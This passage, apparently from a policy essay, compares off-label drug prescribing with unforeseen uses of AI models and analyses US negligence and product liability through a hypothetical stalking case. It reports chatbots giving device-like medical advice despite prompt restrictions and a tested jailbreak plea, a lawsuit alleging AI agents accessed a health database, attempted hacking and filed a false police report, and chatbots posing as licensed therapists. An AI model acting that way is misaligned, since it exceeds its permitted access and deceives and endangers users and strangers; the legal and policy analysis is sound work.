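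Adjustment deals with only part of this problem. The off-label rate was about 58% higher than the approved rate before adjustment and 44% higher afterwards, so measured differences explained some of the gap. Unmeasured differences, such as how frail a patient looked to the doctor, could explain more. The number of medicines a patient took mattered a great deal. McGill University's *Beware off-label prescription drug use* reports that patients on eight or more drugs had over five times the risk of those on one or two.

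Doctors may also have been more likely to notice harm in some patients than in others. Patients who saw the same doctor more consistently had more recorded adverse events. Seeing a familiar doctor seems unlikely to make drugs more dangerous, so perhaps these doctors were better at spotting reactions. A doctor who knows that a treatment is unproven may likewise watch the patient more closely and stop the drug sooner.

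Off-label patients on well-supported treatments did not clearly do badly, though they should have if off-label patients were simply sicker. Doctors might still use unsupported treatments mainly for their most difficult cases, which could explain the difference. Although it would take a trial to confirm, the better explanation is probably that weak evidence is itself a risk, because nobody has worked out the right dose or which patients should avoid the drug.

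The evidence conflicts on whether off-label prescribing is less safe for children. *Off-Label Medication* (Rusz, Ősz et al., 2021) cites a meta-analysis that found no significant difference in adverse events between approved and off-label use. *Serious Adverse Drug Reactions Associated with Off-Label and Unlicensed Drug Use* (Joksimovic, Spasic et al., 2026) found that, among reports from Serbia, those involving off-label or unlicensed drugs more often described serious reactions. Such reports include only children who had a reaction, so they can't show how often reactions happen.

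### Patients who had run out of approved treatments

The Quebec study counted only harms, but Danés and colleagues examined both benefits and harms in 226 patients who received off-label drugs at five public hospitals in Catalonia between May 2011 and May 2012. These patients had typically already tried three other treatments, and the hospital's medical director had to authorise each prescription. The evidence for the treatment was weak in 51.8% of cases.

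Within six months, 31.4% of the patients had a complete response, which for anal fissure meant healing. Another 36.3% improved partly and 4.9% stopped getting worse. About a quarter had adverse effects, which were severe in 11 patients (4.9%). One of these 11, who had the muscle-weakness disease myasthenia gravis, died of chickenpox pneumonia after doctors added rituximab to other drugs that suppress the immune system. The off-label drugs cost nearly €1 million, about 28% of it for patients who did not respond.

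The study had no control group, so although these results sound good for people who had already tried several treatments without success, nobody knows how many would have improved anyway. People tend to start a new treatment when they are at their worst, and some illnesses then ease by themselves. Most patients were also taking other medicines, often steroids, which may explain some of the improvement.

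Patients on well-supported treatments responded only slightly more often than those on poorly supported ones, 76.9% against 70.4%. This does not show that evidence makes no difference, because the study had little more than 100 patients in each group, spread across dozens of diseases, and could easily have missed a real gap.

After China tightened its rules with a law requiring evidence for off-label use, the share of off-label use without sufficient evidence fell in the obstetrics department of one hospital in Lianyungang. *Off-label drug use in China after the Physician Law (2021)* (Liang and Cai, 2025) reports that between the first half of 2021 and the first half of 2022, this share fell from 8.29% to 2.51% for outpatients and from 30.00% to 9.03% for inpatients.

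The law may have helped, but these figures can't prove it because they come from one department, with no comparison group. A new head of pharmacy or a change in the mix of patients could have had a similar effect. The law also took effect only in March 2022, two months into the "after" period. Doctors there may have prepared for it early, but many hospitals elsewhere evidently hadn't. In a later survey of 415 hospitals, fewer than half had a procedure for reviewing off-label use, and at an obstetrics and gynaecology department in Bengbu, 62.09% of off-label use still lacked sufficient evidence.

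### Who finds the new uses

The main argument for leaving doctors free to prescribe off-label is that they discover new uses for drugs. Researchers tested this with the 29 drugs containing new active molecules that the FDA approved in 1998. They found 143 new uses in five years of medical literature and asked the people who first reported each one how they had found it. Practising clinicians had discovered 82 of these uses (57%) in the course of their work, independently of drug companies and university researchers.

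This is good evidence that users find many of the ideas, but it doesn't show that the ideas are good. A first report may describe only a few patients, and the researchers didn't count how many of the 143 uses held up in later testing. They also relied partly on authors' own accounts of who deserved credit.

A doctor who finds a valuable off-label use has little reason to publicise it. Von Hippel, DeMonaco and de Jong found in *Market failure in the diffusion of clinician-developed innovations* that such doctors typically put little effort into spreading their discoveries, even though the effort works when they make it. The doctor would have to write the papers and give the talks, while other doctors' patients would get most of the benefit.

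Drug companies can afford to run trials and tell every doctor the results, but they lose interest once cheap generic versions are on sale. *Missing Markets for Innovation* (2026), from the American think tank ITIF, reports an estimate that stronger incentives could have led to the development of roughly 200 to 800 more uses for existing drugs. The range is wide because nobody can observe what companies would have done under different rules. Still, the estimate suggests that letting doctors experiment is not enough to get good ideas tested.

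### Hives, heartbeats and alcohol

Omalizumab is an asthma drug that doctors also tried on chronic urticaria, a condition in which itchy hives keep coming back. Seven of the Catalan patients took it for this. Five were able to stop taking steroids and had few or no symptoms, one improved partly and one didn't respond. Seven patients are too few to show that the drug works, but a clinical trial then showed that it helped people whose hives persisted despite antihistamines. The European Medicines Agency's expert committee recommended approving it for that use. Some patients had therefore benefited before the approval, and the trial gave doctors good reason to offer the drug to others.

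In the 1980s, heart doctors had a plausible reason to think that the drugs encainide and flecainide would save lives. The drugs suppress extra heartbeats, and heart attack survivors who have many extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether they did (American College of Cardiology, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 2010).

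The organisers first gave patients the drugs to find those whose extra heartbeats the drugs could suppress. They then randomly assigned 1,498 of these patients to encainide, flecainide or a matching placebo. The drugs suppressed extra heartbeats as doctors expected, but they also killed people. After ten months on average, 60 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died of heart problems, compared with 21 of the 743 on placebo.

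An individual doctor could hardly have noticed the harm from the drugs. At the trial's rates, one or two of 20 such patients would die from heart problems with the drugs, and one or none without them. Since all 20 had already survived a heart attack, a doctor would naturally blame the disease for any deaths.

Many of the prescriptions that CAST discredited were on-label because, as the trade newsletter Pink Sheet reports, the FDA had approved both drugs for mild as well as life-threatening arrhythmias. Prescriptions for patients with no symptoms were probably off-label. The FDA narrowed the labels in April 1989, according to Pink Sheet's *Lilly Decabid and Knoll Rythmol Use Should Be Limited to Lifethreatening Arrhythmias*. Approval had not protected patients because nobody had established whether the drugs prevented deaths.

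Doctors responded quickly to the results. Sales of this class of drugs fell by 75%, according to *Impact of the Food and Drug Administration approval of flecainide*. That study also found that the national death rate from coronary disease had been falling steadily, which is a reason for caution about very large estimates of how many people the drugs killed. But the drugs could still have killed many people, since extra deaths among a limited group of patients could easily go unnoticed in national figures.

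Baclofen, a muscle relaxant, has a more mixed record. Olivier Ameisen, a French cardiologist who was dependent on alcohol, reported in the mid-2000s that high doses had ended his craving. His 2008 book made the treatment famous, and many French doctors began to prescribe it off-label. In 2014 France's medicines agency issued a temporary recommendation for this use, under a monitored scheme that has since been replaced.

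Two French trials, each with 320 patients, then had different results. In the Bacloville trial, which allowed up to 300 milligrams a day, more patients on baclofen than on placebo had stopped drinking or cut down to a low-risk level after a year. The Alpadir trial, which had a target dose of 180 milligrams a day, found no significant difference in abstinence. A study of French health insurance records found that patients on more than 180 milligrams of baclofen a day were over twice as likely to die as patients on approved drugs for alcohol dependence. Doctors may have given the highest doses to the heaviest drinkers, which would exaggerate baclofen's role in those deaths.

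The agency limited the dose of baclofen to 80 milligrams in 2017 and approved the drug for alcohol dependence in 2018 with the same limit. This compromise was reasonable but uncomfortable. The limit is far below the maximum doses in both trials, so they provide little evidence of how well the approved dose works.

### Evidence, monitoring and promotion

Off-label drugs seem to do best when someone has tested their effect on the outcome patients care about. Such tests are expensive, and rare diseases may have too few patients to run them. Danés and colleagues suggest keeping registers of off-label patients in the meantime. A register can reveal an unusual reaction or a treatment that almost never works. It is much less likely to reveal a harm like the one in CAST, where the deaths looked like deaths from the disease and only a comparison with untreated patients revealed the drugs' role.

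Promotion can spread a use faster than the evidence for it. Pink Sheet reports that documents released at a congressional hearing showed Bristol-Myers had promoted encainide for mild arrhythmias while the FDA was trying to persuade the company to revise its promotional material. Neurontin's marketing is another example. But promotion doesn't always have this effect. ITIF's *How Off-Label Use of Medicines Drives Health Care Use and Disability* (2023) describes a study of Seroquel, an antipsychotic whose maker, AstraZeneca, paid $520 million over allegations of off-label promotion. The study found that sales visits to doctors did not substantially increase off-label prescribing of the drug, and if anything shifted prescriptions toward approved uses. Perhaps doctors had already heard about the other uses from colleagues.

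However large its effect, promotion favors patented drugs. A company with a patented drug can pay people to visit thousands of doctors, while a doctor who finds a good use for a cheap old drug may tell only a few colleagues. How widely a treatment is used is therefore a poor guide to how well it works.

Better records would help doctors judge for themselves. Eguale and colleagues propose that electronic health records show a drug's approval status and the strength of the evidence when a doctor prescribes it, and then track what happens to the patient. The researchers could separate the well-supported uses from the rest only because Quebec's doctors were already recording the reason for each prescription.

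## Where the comparison with drugs holds and where it fails

A company that hosts a model can keep more detailed records of use than the Quebec doctors did. A chat log contains the user's whole request, often with the reason for it in the user's own words. But the doctors also recorded why they stopped a drug, while a chat log usually ends before anyone knows whether the advice worked or hurt anyone.

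Other differences between drugs and AI models depend on how the developer released the model:

| | Prescription drug | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved list of uses | Yes, on the label | No, only the developer's list of forbidden uses | No, only forbidden uses in a licence |
| Licensed expert between product and person | A doctor | Usually nobody | Usually nobody |
| Record of each use | A prescription, often without the reason | The whole conversation, if the company keeps it | Nothing that reaches the developer |
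| Who bears the harm | Nearly always the patient | The user or a stranger | The user or a stranger |
| Can the seller see and stop a use? | No | Often | No |
| Can the seller recall the product? | Yes, except doses already taken | Yes, for everybody at once | No |

### What the seller can see and stop

The makers of terbutaline could tell from sales figures that obstetricians were buying an asthma drug, but they couldn't stop a doctor from prescribing it. Halden, the developer in the letting agency example, could have found the clerk's requests among those arriving through Postern's account and blocked them. It seems fair that a drug maker commits no crime just by knowing about an off-label use, since it can do so little to prevent it. A company that learns of a harmful use of its hosted model and keeps answering the requests has a much weaker excuse, because it provides the help itself each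 time.

Monitoring, though, may require companies to look at confidential information, and it is unclear how closely they watch, as Henderson and Lemley (2024) point out in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*. Monitoring can also miss harmful requests, because an email meant to trick someone into revealing a password can look exactly like an honest one.

A developer that releases open weights has less control than a drug maker. A drug maker can recall unsold stock, and patients eventually use up the rest, but a copied model never runs out. Meta at first sent legal notices to websites that hosted unofficial copies of its Llama model. According to Henderson and Lemley, Meta gave up as the copies spread and people began to contest the notices.

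### A product with no fixed purpose

A drug label can list approved uses because a drug has only a few. Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine*, show how quickly such a list becomes inadequate for a language model, even one built for medicine. They imagine a tool that reads chest X-rays and helps family doctors decide whom to refer for suspected lung cancer. Its maker intends it for patients aged 40 to 85 with common symptoms and not for emergencies.

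One doctor asks the tool to report on signs of lung cancer, as the maker expected. Another uploads an X-ray and asks it to rule out a lung abscess. The tool can answer that too, so it now helps diagnose patients with other lung diseases, a use nobody assessed. The second doctor has changed how the tool is used by typing a different sentence, and may not have noticed.

European device law requires the maker to start from an intended use, identify and reduce the risks of that use, and then monitor the device for problems. Onitiu and colleagues want makers of medical language models to start instead from the people who might use the model and the tasks it might perform. This would catch the abscess case, which any lung doctor could have predicted. But no maker could foresee every question a doctor might ask, so hospitals would have to notice some of the new uses themselves.

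General chatbots are a harder case because their makers say they aren't for medicine. American law defines a medical device partly by whether its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment, and software can qualify. The FDA's guidance exempts some software that advises doctors if it leaves the decision to them and lets them review the basis for its recommendations. Software counts as a device if it gives a specific instruction about treatment, or if it advises in an emergency, when the doctor has no time to check it.

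Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested whether two general chatbots, GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3, could stay within the exemption. They told each model to act as a support tool in a doctor's office, explained that the FDA had not authorised it as a device, and instructed it not to replace a professional's judgment. They then presented cases from five medical specialties, five times each, so each model gave 25 answers to each kind of request.

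On preventive care, the final answers from both GPT-4 and Llama-3 followed the rules, although Llama-3 sometimes began a forbidden answer and then replaced it with an apology. In emergencies such as a cardiac arrest or an opioid overdose, GPT-4 gave device-like advice every time and Llama-3 did so in 52% of its answers. Adding 48 examples from the FDA's guidance did not change these rates. The researchers also tried a jailbreak in which the user pleads that he is only an intern and doesn't know what to do, but GPT-4 gave device-like advice less often after the plea than before it.

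Weissman and colleagues judged all the advice clinically appropriate, so this doesn't show that the chatbots were dangerous. Much of the advice was what any bystander should do, such as calling an ambulance or giving naloxone for an overdose. A chatbot that withheld this advice would have followed its instructions, but someone might have died as a result. However, the paper's examples include Llama-3 suggesting aspirin for a stroke and for an opioid overdose. Aspirin can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding and doesn't treat an opioid overdose.

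The experiment used 2024 models and tried to restrain them only with prompts. Newer models may follow such instructions better, and the FDA has since revised its guidance, in January 2026. But a model that can give good medical advice will still be useful to people whose doctor is unavailable, whatever its maker says it is for.

### What the seller says and what the product does

A court doesn't have to accept a chatbot developer's disclaimer, just as it wouldn't accept a "for research only" label on a packet of Viagra's active ingredient. The FDA has said that merely knowing about an unapproved use doesn't amount to intent, but that assurance applies to products it has already approved or cleared. The developer of a chatbot the FDA hasn't authorised therefore can't simply rely on it.

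A model's ability to give medical advice and its developer's knowledge that people use it that way are not enough to show that the developer intended medical use. If they were, every capable general model would be a medical device, even though most people use it for other things. But a disclaimer should not settle the matter either, because then no chatbot that carried one would be a device, however many people consulted it about chest pain.

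A better question is how the company presents and designs the particular product. Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argue that OpenAI's ChatGPT Health is a medical device because its intended use includes diagnosing people from their symptoms and referring them for care. The name alone makes the case stronger than it would be for an ordinary chatbot, much as turpentine became a drug when someone sold it as Hamlin's Wizard Oil. Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues (2025), in *If a therapy bot walks like a duck*, go further by proposing to regulate chatbots that behave like therapists according to what they do. Their approach would cover a company that built a chatbot to act as a therapist but avoided medical words in its advertising. It is less clear how regulators should treat a general model that a user has turned into a therapist.

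Regulators could also stop tying permission to particular uses. In an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Weissman suggests a broader authorisation for "generalized" decision support. He thinks this would probably be easier than holding a model to one purpose, but doesn't think anyone yet knows how to ensure safety across such a wide range of uses.

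### Terms of use as a label

Developers' terms of use are a little like a drug label. They commonly forbid illegal activity, impersonation and tailored medical, legal or financial advice without a professional's review. But a drug label is based on trials and needs the FDA's approval, while a developer writes its own terms. As Security Boulevard's *AI Governance by Terms of Service Is Not Governance at All* (2026) argues, a company can amend, waive or selectively enforce them. Davidson, Muir and colleagues (2026) compared the terms of five large providers and found that they differed substantially in how strict and specific they were. Two companies can therefore sell similar models under quite different rules, whereas a generic drug must carry the same label as the original.

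Terms of use also differ from drug labels because they are supposed to bind the user, while a label informs doctors and leaves them free to depart from it. Henderson and Lemley doubt that terms of use can bind users.

The argument begins with copyright. A licence permits something the owner could otherwise forbid, so a developer must own something before it can attach conditions. But an automated process produces both a model's weights and its answers, and American copyright generally requires a human author. The weights may also be purely functional, which would be another reason to deny them protection. If nobody owns the copyright, a person who ignores the licence does not infringe it.

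The developer could instead sue a user for breach of contract, but only if that user agreed to the contract. A person who copies a model's answer from a website, or gets the weights from a friend, may never have agreed to it. Some courts also refuse to enforce contracts that forbid copying what copyright law allows people to copy. Hacking laws might help in some cases, but Henderson and Lemley expect them to do little against ordinary misuse.

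The companies' behaviour was consistent with these doubts. As of 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its rules on responsible use. Companies closed accounts instead, as OpenAI did when a developer used its model to imitate the presidential candidate Dean Phillips. The models themselves often answered requests for medical, legal and financial advice that the terms forbade.

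Microsoft has since sued over misuse, but the case is a poor test of its terms. In December 2024 it sued a group that had sold access to Microsoft's image generator, which people used to make sexual pictures of celebrities without their consent. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) emphasises that its terms prohibited this, and reports that a court order let the company seize a website the group depended on. Yet none of the seven claims in Microsoft's *Amended Complaint* (2025) is for breach of those terms. They concern hacking, getting round technical protections, misusing the Microsoft trademark, racketeering, trespass and interference with customers' contracts.

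Microsoft could make most of these claims because the defendants had used stolen customer credentials. It even sued three users who, as far as it could tell, had made no forbidden images. Microsoft would have found it much harder to sue someone on these grounds for making forbidden images through a legitimate account.

Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) describes a different breach. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to train their own. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic called for coordinated action by industry and policymakers. By April it was sharing information with OpenAI and Google to detect such breaches, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China*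 (2026). This was a serious effort to enforce the terms, but it protected the companies from competitors. A company has less commercial reason to spend money protecting a stranger like the former tenant.

Even unenforceable terms of use could warn people who saw them. Few users read them, so a caution in the answer itself would probably reach more people. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) looked for such cautions in models' answers to medical questions and interpretations of medical images. It found them in 26.3% of language models' outputs in 2022 and 0.97% in 2025. People might just learn to skip a caution that appeared on every answer, so the more frequent cautions of 2022 weren't necessarily safer. But a developer can't easily argue that it warned its users if the warning appears only in a document they never opened.

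Henderson and Lemley conclude that legislators should decide which uses of AI to forbid. Unlike terms of use, a statute can bind people who never agreed to it. It also spares researchers and competitors from restrictions that a company imposes mainly for its own benefit.

### When there is no doctor in between

A drug label can be full of technical warnings because a doctor reads it. In *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, Etkin and Joralemon (2026) argue that how this learned intermediary rule applies to advice from AI depends on who receives the advice.

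Suppose first that a hospital's record system uses AI to flag drug interactions, and a doctor considers both the flag and the patient before deciding what to do. Etkin and Joralemon think the rule may still protect the developer from a claim that it failed to warn the patient, because a qualified person stands between the developer and the patient. To keep that protection, the developer has to tell the hospital if it discovers that the system misses interactions in patients with bad kidneys.

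Some scholars object that a doctor can't be a real intermediary if she can't see how the system reached its answer. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* (2026), a paper on misdiagnosis by AI, adds that asking the model to explain its answer doesn't solve this, because the explanation is another output and may cite a real article that doesn't support the claim. This is a weakness, but doctors also prescribe drugs whose workings nobody fully understands. They can do so responsibly because trials have shown how often the drugs help and harm. A doctor could likewise use AI without seeing its reasoning if she knew how often it was wrong about patients like hers, but she won't know that for a newly discovered use.

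When a patient asks a chatbot directly, there is no doctor in between, so the reason for protecting the developer disappears and the developer would owe the patient a warning directly. In a 2024 study that Etkin and Joralemon describe, ChatGPT reported no interaction between the Covid drug Paxlovid and verapamil, a heart and blood pressure drug, although together they can cause dangerously low blood pressure. Current models are much better, but the developer's duty would be the same. Courts haven't settled whether negligence, strict product liability or some other theory should govern a patient's claim against the developer.

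In a 2024 survey of 2,406 American adults, 21.5% had used ChatGPT for health information, and nearly a third of those, or at most about 7% of everyone surveyed, had changed their medications because of what it told them. Patients have always brought their own diagnoses to the doctor, but Etkin and Joralemon argue that a chatbot differs from a website because it tailors its answer to the person and tends to go along with what they suggest. Patients also resist when a doctor corrects advice they got by asking their own questions, and in an experiment people couldn't reliably tell inaccurate AI answers from doctors' answers.

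Some patients can't see a doctor or afford a specialist, and Etkin and Joralemon don't conclude that patients should stop asking chatbots. They suggest that doctors may come to have a duty to ask patients whether they have used one. American doctors already have to find out which medicines a patient takes, but they may not learn that she stopped one on a chatbot's advice or is thinking of starting another. Asking would take little time and would involve a doctor in the decision again, although only for patients who have one.

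### Laypeople and strangers

This problem may seem familiar to people who work in medicine. Regulators have managed off-label use for decades by limiting what companies may sell and say, and leaving much of the rest to professional judgment. Hospitals can monitor how their staff use a new tool, whatever its maker intended.

The comparison with drugs holds where a professional uses the model at work. A hospital that adopts an AI system can test it on its own patients and discipline a doctor who ignores the results. Sean Heelan, who identified a real Linux flaw among o3's false alarms, was also a kind of learned intermediary. But no law required him to have any training, and o3 would have answered the same request from a beginner.

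A doctor who prescribes a drug off-label can lose their licence, must keep up with research, and has met the patient. Most chatbot users have no such licence or duty, and many have nobody to tell them they are wrong. The clerk in the letting agency needed no qualification to look for the former tenant, who was not there to object.

Off-label prescribing rarely puts strangers at risk. J.H.'s twins come closest to an exception, since they couldn't consent to terbutaline, but their mother was there and had every reason to protect them. The Catalan patients who risked side effects also stood to get better. But a user who finds a way to make fake nude pictures with an AI model gets what he wants by harming someone else.

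AI agents can also hurt strangers when no user has asked for anything harmful. *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed by Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other groups against five AI companies, alleges that agents gained access to an Australian government health database, tried to hack a university's digital library and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. These allegations concern a model's behaviour more than a capability that a user discovered. But someone whose records were in the database is in much the same position as the former tenant, because neither chose the product and no warning to its users would have let them refuse the risk.

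### What developers and regulators can borrow

The most useful idea to borrow from drug law is that a company can acquire a duty by learning something, even if it has done nothing wrong. A developer does not start selling a medical device just by learning that people use its chatbot to manage their blood pressure. But if it also learns that the chatbot misses a dangerous drug interaction, it should have to act. With a hosted model, that could mean correcting the answer as well as warning people. The duty must also cover what the developer should have known, as it does for drug makers in California. Otherwise, companies would have a reason not to look for problems.

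The line between permitting a use and promoting it is also useful, but it is harder to draw for chatbots. A drug can't recommend itself, so prosecutors look at what the sales staff said. A chatbot can offer to interpret a blood test before the user thinks of asking. Etkin and Joralemon cite a lawsuit in which Kentucky's attorney general alleges that some chatbots on Character.AI called themselves licensed mental health professionals. Such claims promote a use, so a company shouldn't be able to treat them as merely permitting it, at least once it knows that its product makes them.

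Reporting rules need less adjustment. Drug makers must review reports of harm, even from unapproved uses, and the same duty would suit AI developers. But many people harmed by someone else's use of a model wouldn't know which developer to report to. A patient knows which pill she took, but the former tenant has never heard of Halden and may never learn how the clerk found her. Developers would therefore need reports from the firms that build on their models and the organisations that use them, as well as from the people harmed.

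Drug regulators' practice of approving each use separately would be much harder to copy for AI models. A general model has far more uses than anyone could test in trials, and its developer may replace it before a long trial ends. Regulators could still require good evidence for a few uses that are both common and dangerous, such as advice on whether to stop taking a medicine.

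## Negligence and product liability in the United States

No regulator had to approve Halden's model or Postern's assistant, so the former tenant whom the clerk stalked would have to seek compensation in court. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing liability law would be a better way to police AI than new rules. But legal experts doubt that this law is strong enough, and few precedents define how careful a developer must be or who pays when an agent causes harm.

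Tort law is mostly made by state judges, so the woman's chances could differ between California and Florida. But a negligence claim has much the same elements in every state: duty, breach, causation and damages. Halden will also argue that the clerk's crime relieves it of responsibility. Suppose that nobody, at Halden or elsewhere, had evaluated before release whether the model could find a person's address from a few old emails.

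### Duty

A company that creates a risk of physical injury ordinarily owes reasonable care to the people it endangers, even if they never dealt with it. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, traces this duty to *MacPherson v. Buick*, an early twentieth-century case about a defective car. Only the dealership could sue the manufacturer before that case, but afterwards the driver or an injured pedestrian could sue too. The former tenant's position is much like the pedestrian's.

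Halden would answer that she is in effect asking it to protect her from a criminal, and American law generally imposes no duty to control other people. OpenAI argues similarly in a case about the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company replies that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting.

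The argument is stronger for a bystander than for a company whose product helped, as Halden's did when it found the address. Halden could still cite *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), in which New York's highest court held that gun makers did not owe people shot with illegally obtained handguns a duty of care in how they marketed their guns. But the makers had little control over a gun after selling it, whereas Halden's servers handled each of the clerk's requests.

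The lack of an evaluation matters little to whether a duty exists. In *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), the Florida Supreme Court explained that duty depends on whether the defendant's conduct created a general zone of foreseeable risk, and it left the details of the accident to the causation analysis. An agent that searches the web until it finds what its user wants creates an obvious risk for people who don't want to be found.

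The kind of injury could be a bigger obstacle. If the clerk frightened the woman without touching her, or she lost money by moving house, many courts would be reluctant to find a duty. Ramakrishnan wants courts to allow claims for economic and emotional injury when a model's behavior is closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing.

### Breach

Judges often describe reasonable care with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a runaway barge. A defendant is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden, B, is smaller than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

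B < P × L

Suppose that testing for address-finding and blocking it would cost Halden $250,000, including the value of the harmless answers lost to the block. If skipping these precautions creates a 10% chance of a stalking that causes $5 million in harm, the expected loss is $500,000, and Halden should have taken them. If the chance is 1%, the expected loss is $50,000, and Halden was reasonable to skip them.

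Without an evaluation, nobody knows P. This doesn't excuse Halden, because courts consider what a reasonable developer would have found out, and failing to look can itself be the breach. Halden also can't rely entirely on other developers' failure to test for the ability. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats without working radios missed storm warnings and lost the barges they were towing. Most tug owners didn't supply radios, but the court held that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

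The missing evaluation also makes it harder for the woman to prove her case. If Halden had run the test, its records might show how often the model succeeded. Without those records, her experts must estimate the risk by testing a model that Halden may since have changed or withdrawn. For an ability like piano repair, they would have trouble naming any reason to test for it.

Her claim gets much easier to prove from the day a forum reader reported the trick to Halden. The company then knew what the model could do and roughly how, and it has to explain why it did nothing for three weeks.

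### Causation

The woman must show that she probably would not have been harmed if Halden had been careful. If her claim is about testing, she must prove both that reasonable tests would have revealed the ability and that Halden's response would have stopped the clerk.

Causation is difficult to prove for abilities that appear only rarely. If the model finds an address once in 1,000 independent attempts, a test with 100 attempts would probably have missed it, so the plaintiff loses if reasonable care required only 100. The chance of seeing a success passes 50% at 693 attempts, which would cost about $7,000 at the roughly $10 average for the AI Security Institute's hacking runs. Her lawyer would therefore argue that a careful developer spends the $7,000, and the dispute would shift from causation back to breach.

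Halden could also argue that the clerk would have found her anyway, through a people-search website or a rival's model. A jury would probably reject that argument if the clerk had already spent a year looking in the usual places without success.

### The clerk's crime

Someone else's later act can relieve a careless party of liability for an injury. Lawyers call such an act a superseding cause, and a deliberate crime is likely to count as one. But a crime doesn't excuse the careless party if the risk of that crime was part of what made its conduct careless. This rule comes from the Restatement of Torts, a summary of American case law that isn't binding but that judges often follow.

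*Weirum v. RKO General* (1975) applies the same reasoning to reckless driving. A Los Angeles radio station offered a prize to the first listener to find a disc jockey driving around the city. Two teenagers raced after him, and one of them forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station. The station could not have known which listener would cause a crash or where, but it should have expected young people to drive dangerously to win.

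Courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, so Halden would seldom defeat a claim by saying, even truthfully, that nobody could have foreseen a letting clerk feeding in a former tenant's old emails. To win on foreseeability, it would need to claim something broader, such as that nobody could have expected users to find a way of locating people who were hiding. A developer selling a general model for use in web-searching agents can hardly say that. Developers also publish warnings that weaken this defence, such as OpenAI's caution that better elicitation could improve o3's hacking results. Such warnings are good practice, but an injured person can quote them as evidence that the company foresaw the danger.

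A developer should not be liable just because it knew that users would discover new capabilities. Every developer of a general tool knows that, and if it were enough, negligence would turn into strict liability. The woman has to connect the forecast to a kind of harm and to a precaution that Halden should have taken.

A developer can guard against well-known dangers such as stalking, fraud and hacking with specific tests. Precautions against abilities nobody could have named have to be more general, such as a safety margin at release, monitoring for suspicious use, and a reporting address that somebody reads. A court could therefore decide that Halden had no reason to test this trick with old emails and still find it careless because it had not prepared for unexpected abilities.

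### Damages

A successful claimant can recover medical costs, lost earnings and compensation for pain and distress. How much the woman receives may depend on how her state divides liability when the main wrongdoer has no money. In California, any defendant may have to pay the entire economic loss, but a careless defendant pays only its own share of the compensation for pain and distress.

Suppose a California jury awards the woman $200,000 for economic loss and $800,000 for distress, and assigns 80% of the fault to the clerk and 20% to Halden. If the clerk has no money, Halden pays the full $200,000 and 20% of the $800,000, for a total of $360,000, and the woman does not receive the other $640,000.

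Punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant, usually require malice or a conscious disregard of danger. A developer that never thought of the capability is unlikely to meet that standard, but one that avoided testing for it out of fear of the result might.

### Defective products

The woman could also claim that the assistant or the model was a defective product. Sharkey describes three kinds of defect:

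- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own blueprint, such as a hairline crack in a bottle.
- A design defect is an unreasonable danger in the blueprint itself.
- A warning defect is a failure to tell people about risks that aren't obvious.

Most American courts apply truly strict liability only to manufacturing defects. For design defects, judges generally ask the jury to weigh the product's risks against its benefits, and some require the claimant to identify a safer alternative that would have kept the product useful. For warnings, they ask what was reasonable. A claim about a discovered ability will nearly always concern design or warnings, since every copy of a model matches the intended design. So "strict" product liability may help the woman less than its name suggests.

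A design claim looks easier to make against Postern than against Halden. Postern could have built an assistant that refuses to look for private addresses and still handles the agency's email. Halden can't remove the model's ability to connect scraps of information without ruining the model for everyone, so the woman would have to argue for a filter or closer monitoring.

A user's misuse of a product doesn't automatically defeat a negligence or product liability claim. People stand on chairs, so a chair maker must expect it. Likewise, an AI developer must expect users to try role-play and other well-known ways to get around a model's refusals.

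Warnings are less useful, because the clerk would have taken a warning about address-finding as a suggestion to try it. But Halden could usefully have warned Postern and the agency, which both had the power and a reason to stop him.

### Changes made by someone else

A manufacturer can often defend itself by showing that someone substantially altered the product after the sale. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker injured his hand through the opening. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer wasn't liable for the design, even though it knew what the factory was doing.

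The same court qualified this in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), after a meat grinder maimed a 17-year-old whose employer had removed its guard. The manufacturer might still be liable for failing to warn of the danger of using the grinder without the guard, even if removing the guard defeated a claim about the design.

Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model to remove its refusals is much like the factory that cut the gate. Under these decisions, a developer could avoid liability for the design and still have to warn about alterations it knew were common. The person who removed the refusals needs no warning, but a firm that later builds on the altered copy might. A prompt or an ordinary scaffold is harder to call an alteration, because it leaves the weights unchanged and developers sell access so that people can write prompts and build scaffolds.

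Sharkey would extend the original maker's duties further. In *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a turbine maker could have to warn about asbestos parts that others added later. Sharkey suggests that the maker of an image generator might similarly have to warn or add safeguards once it learns that people are fine-tuning the model to make sexual images of children.

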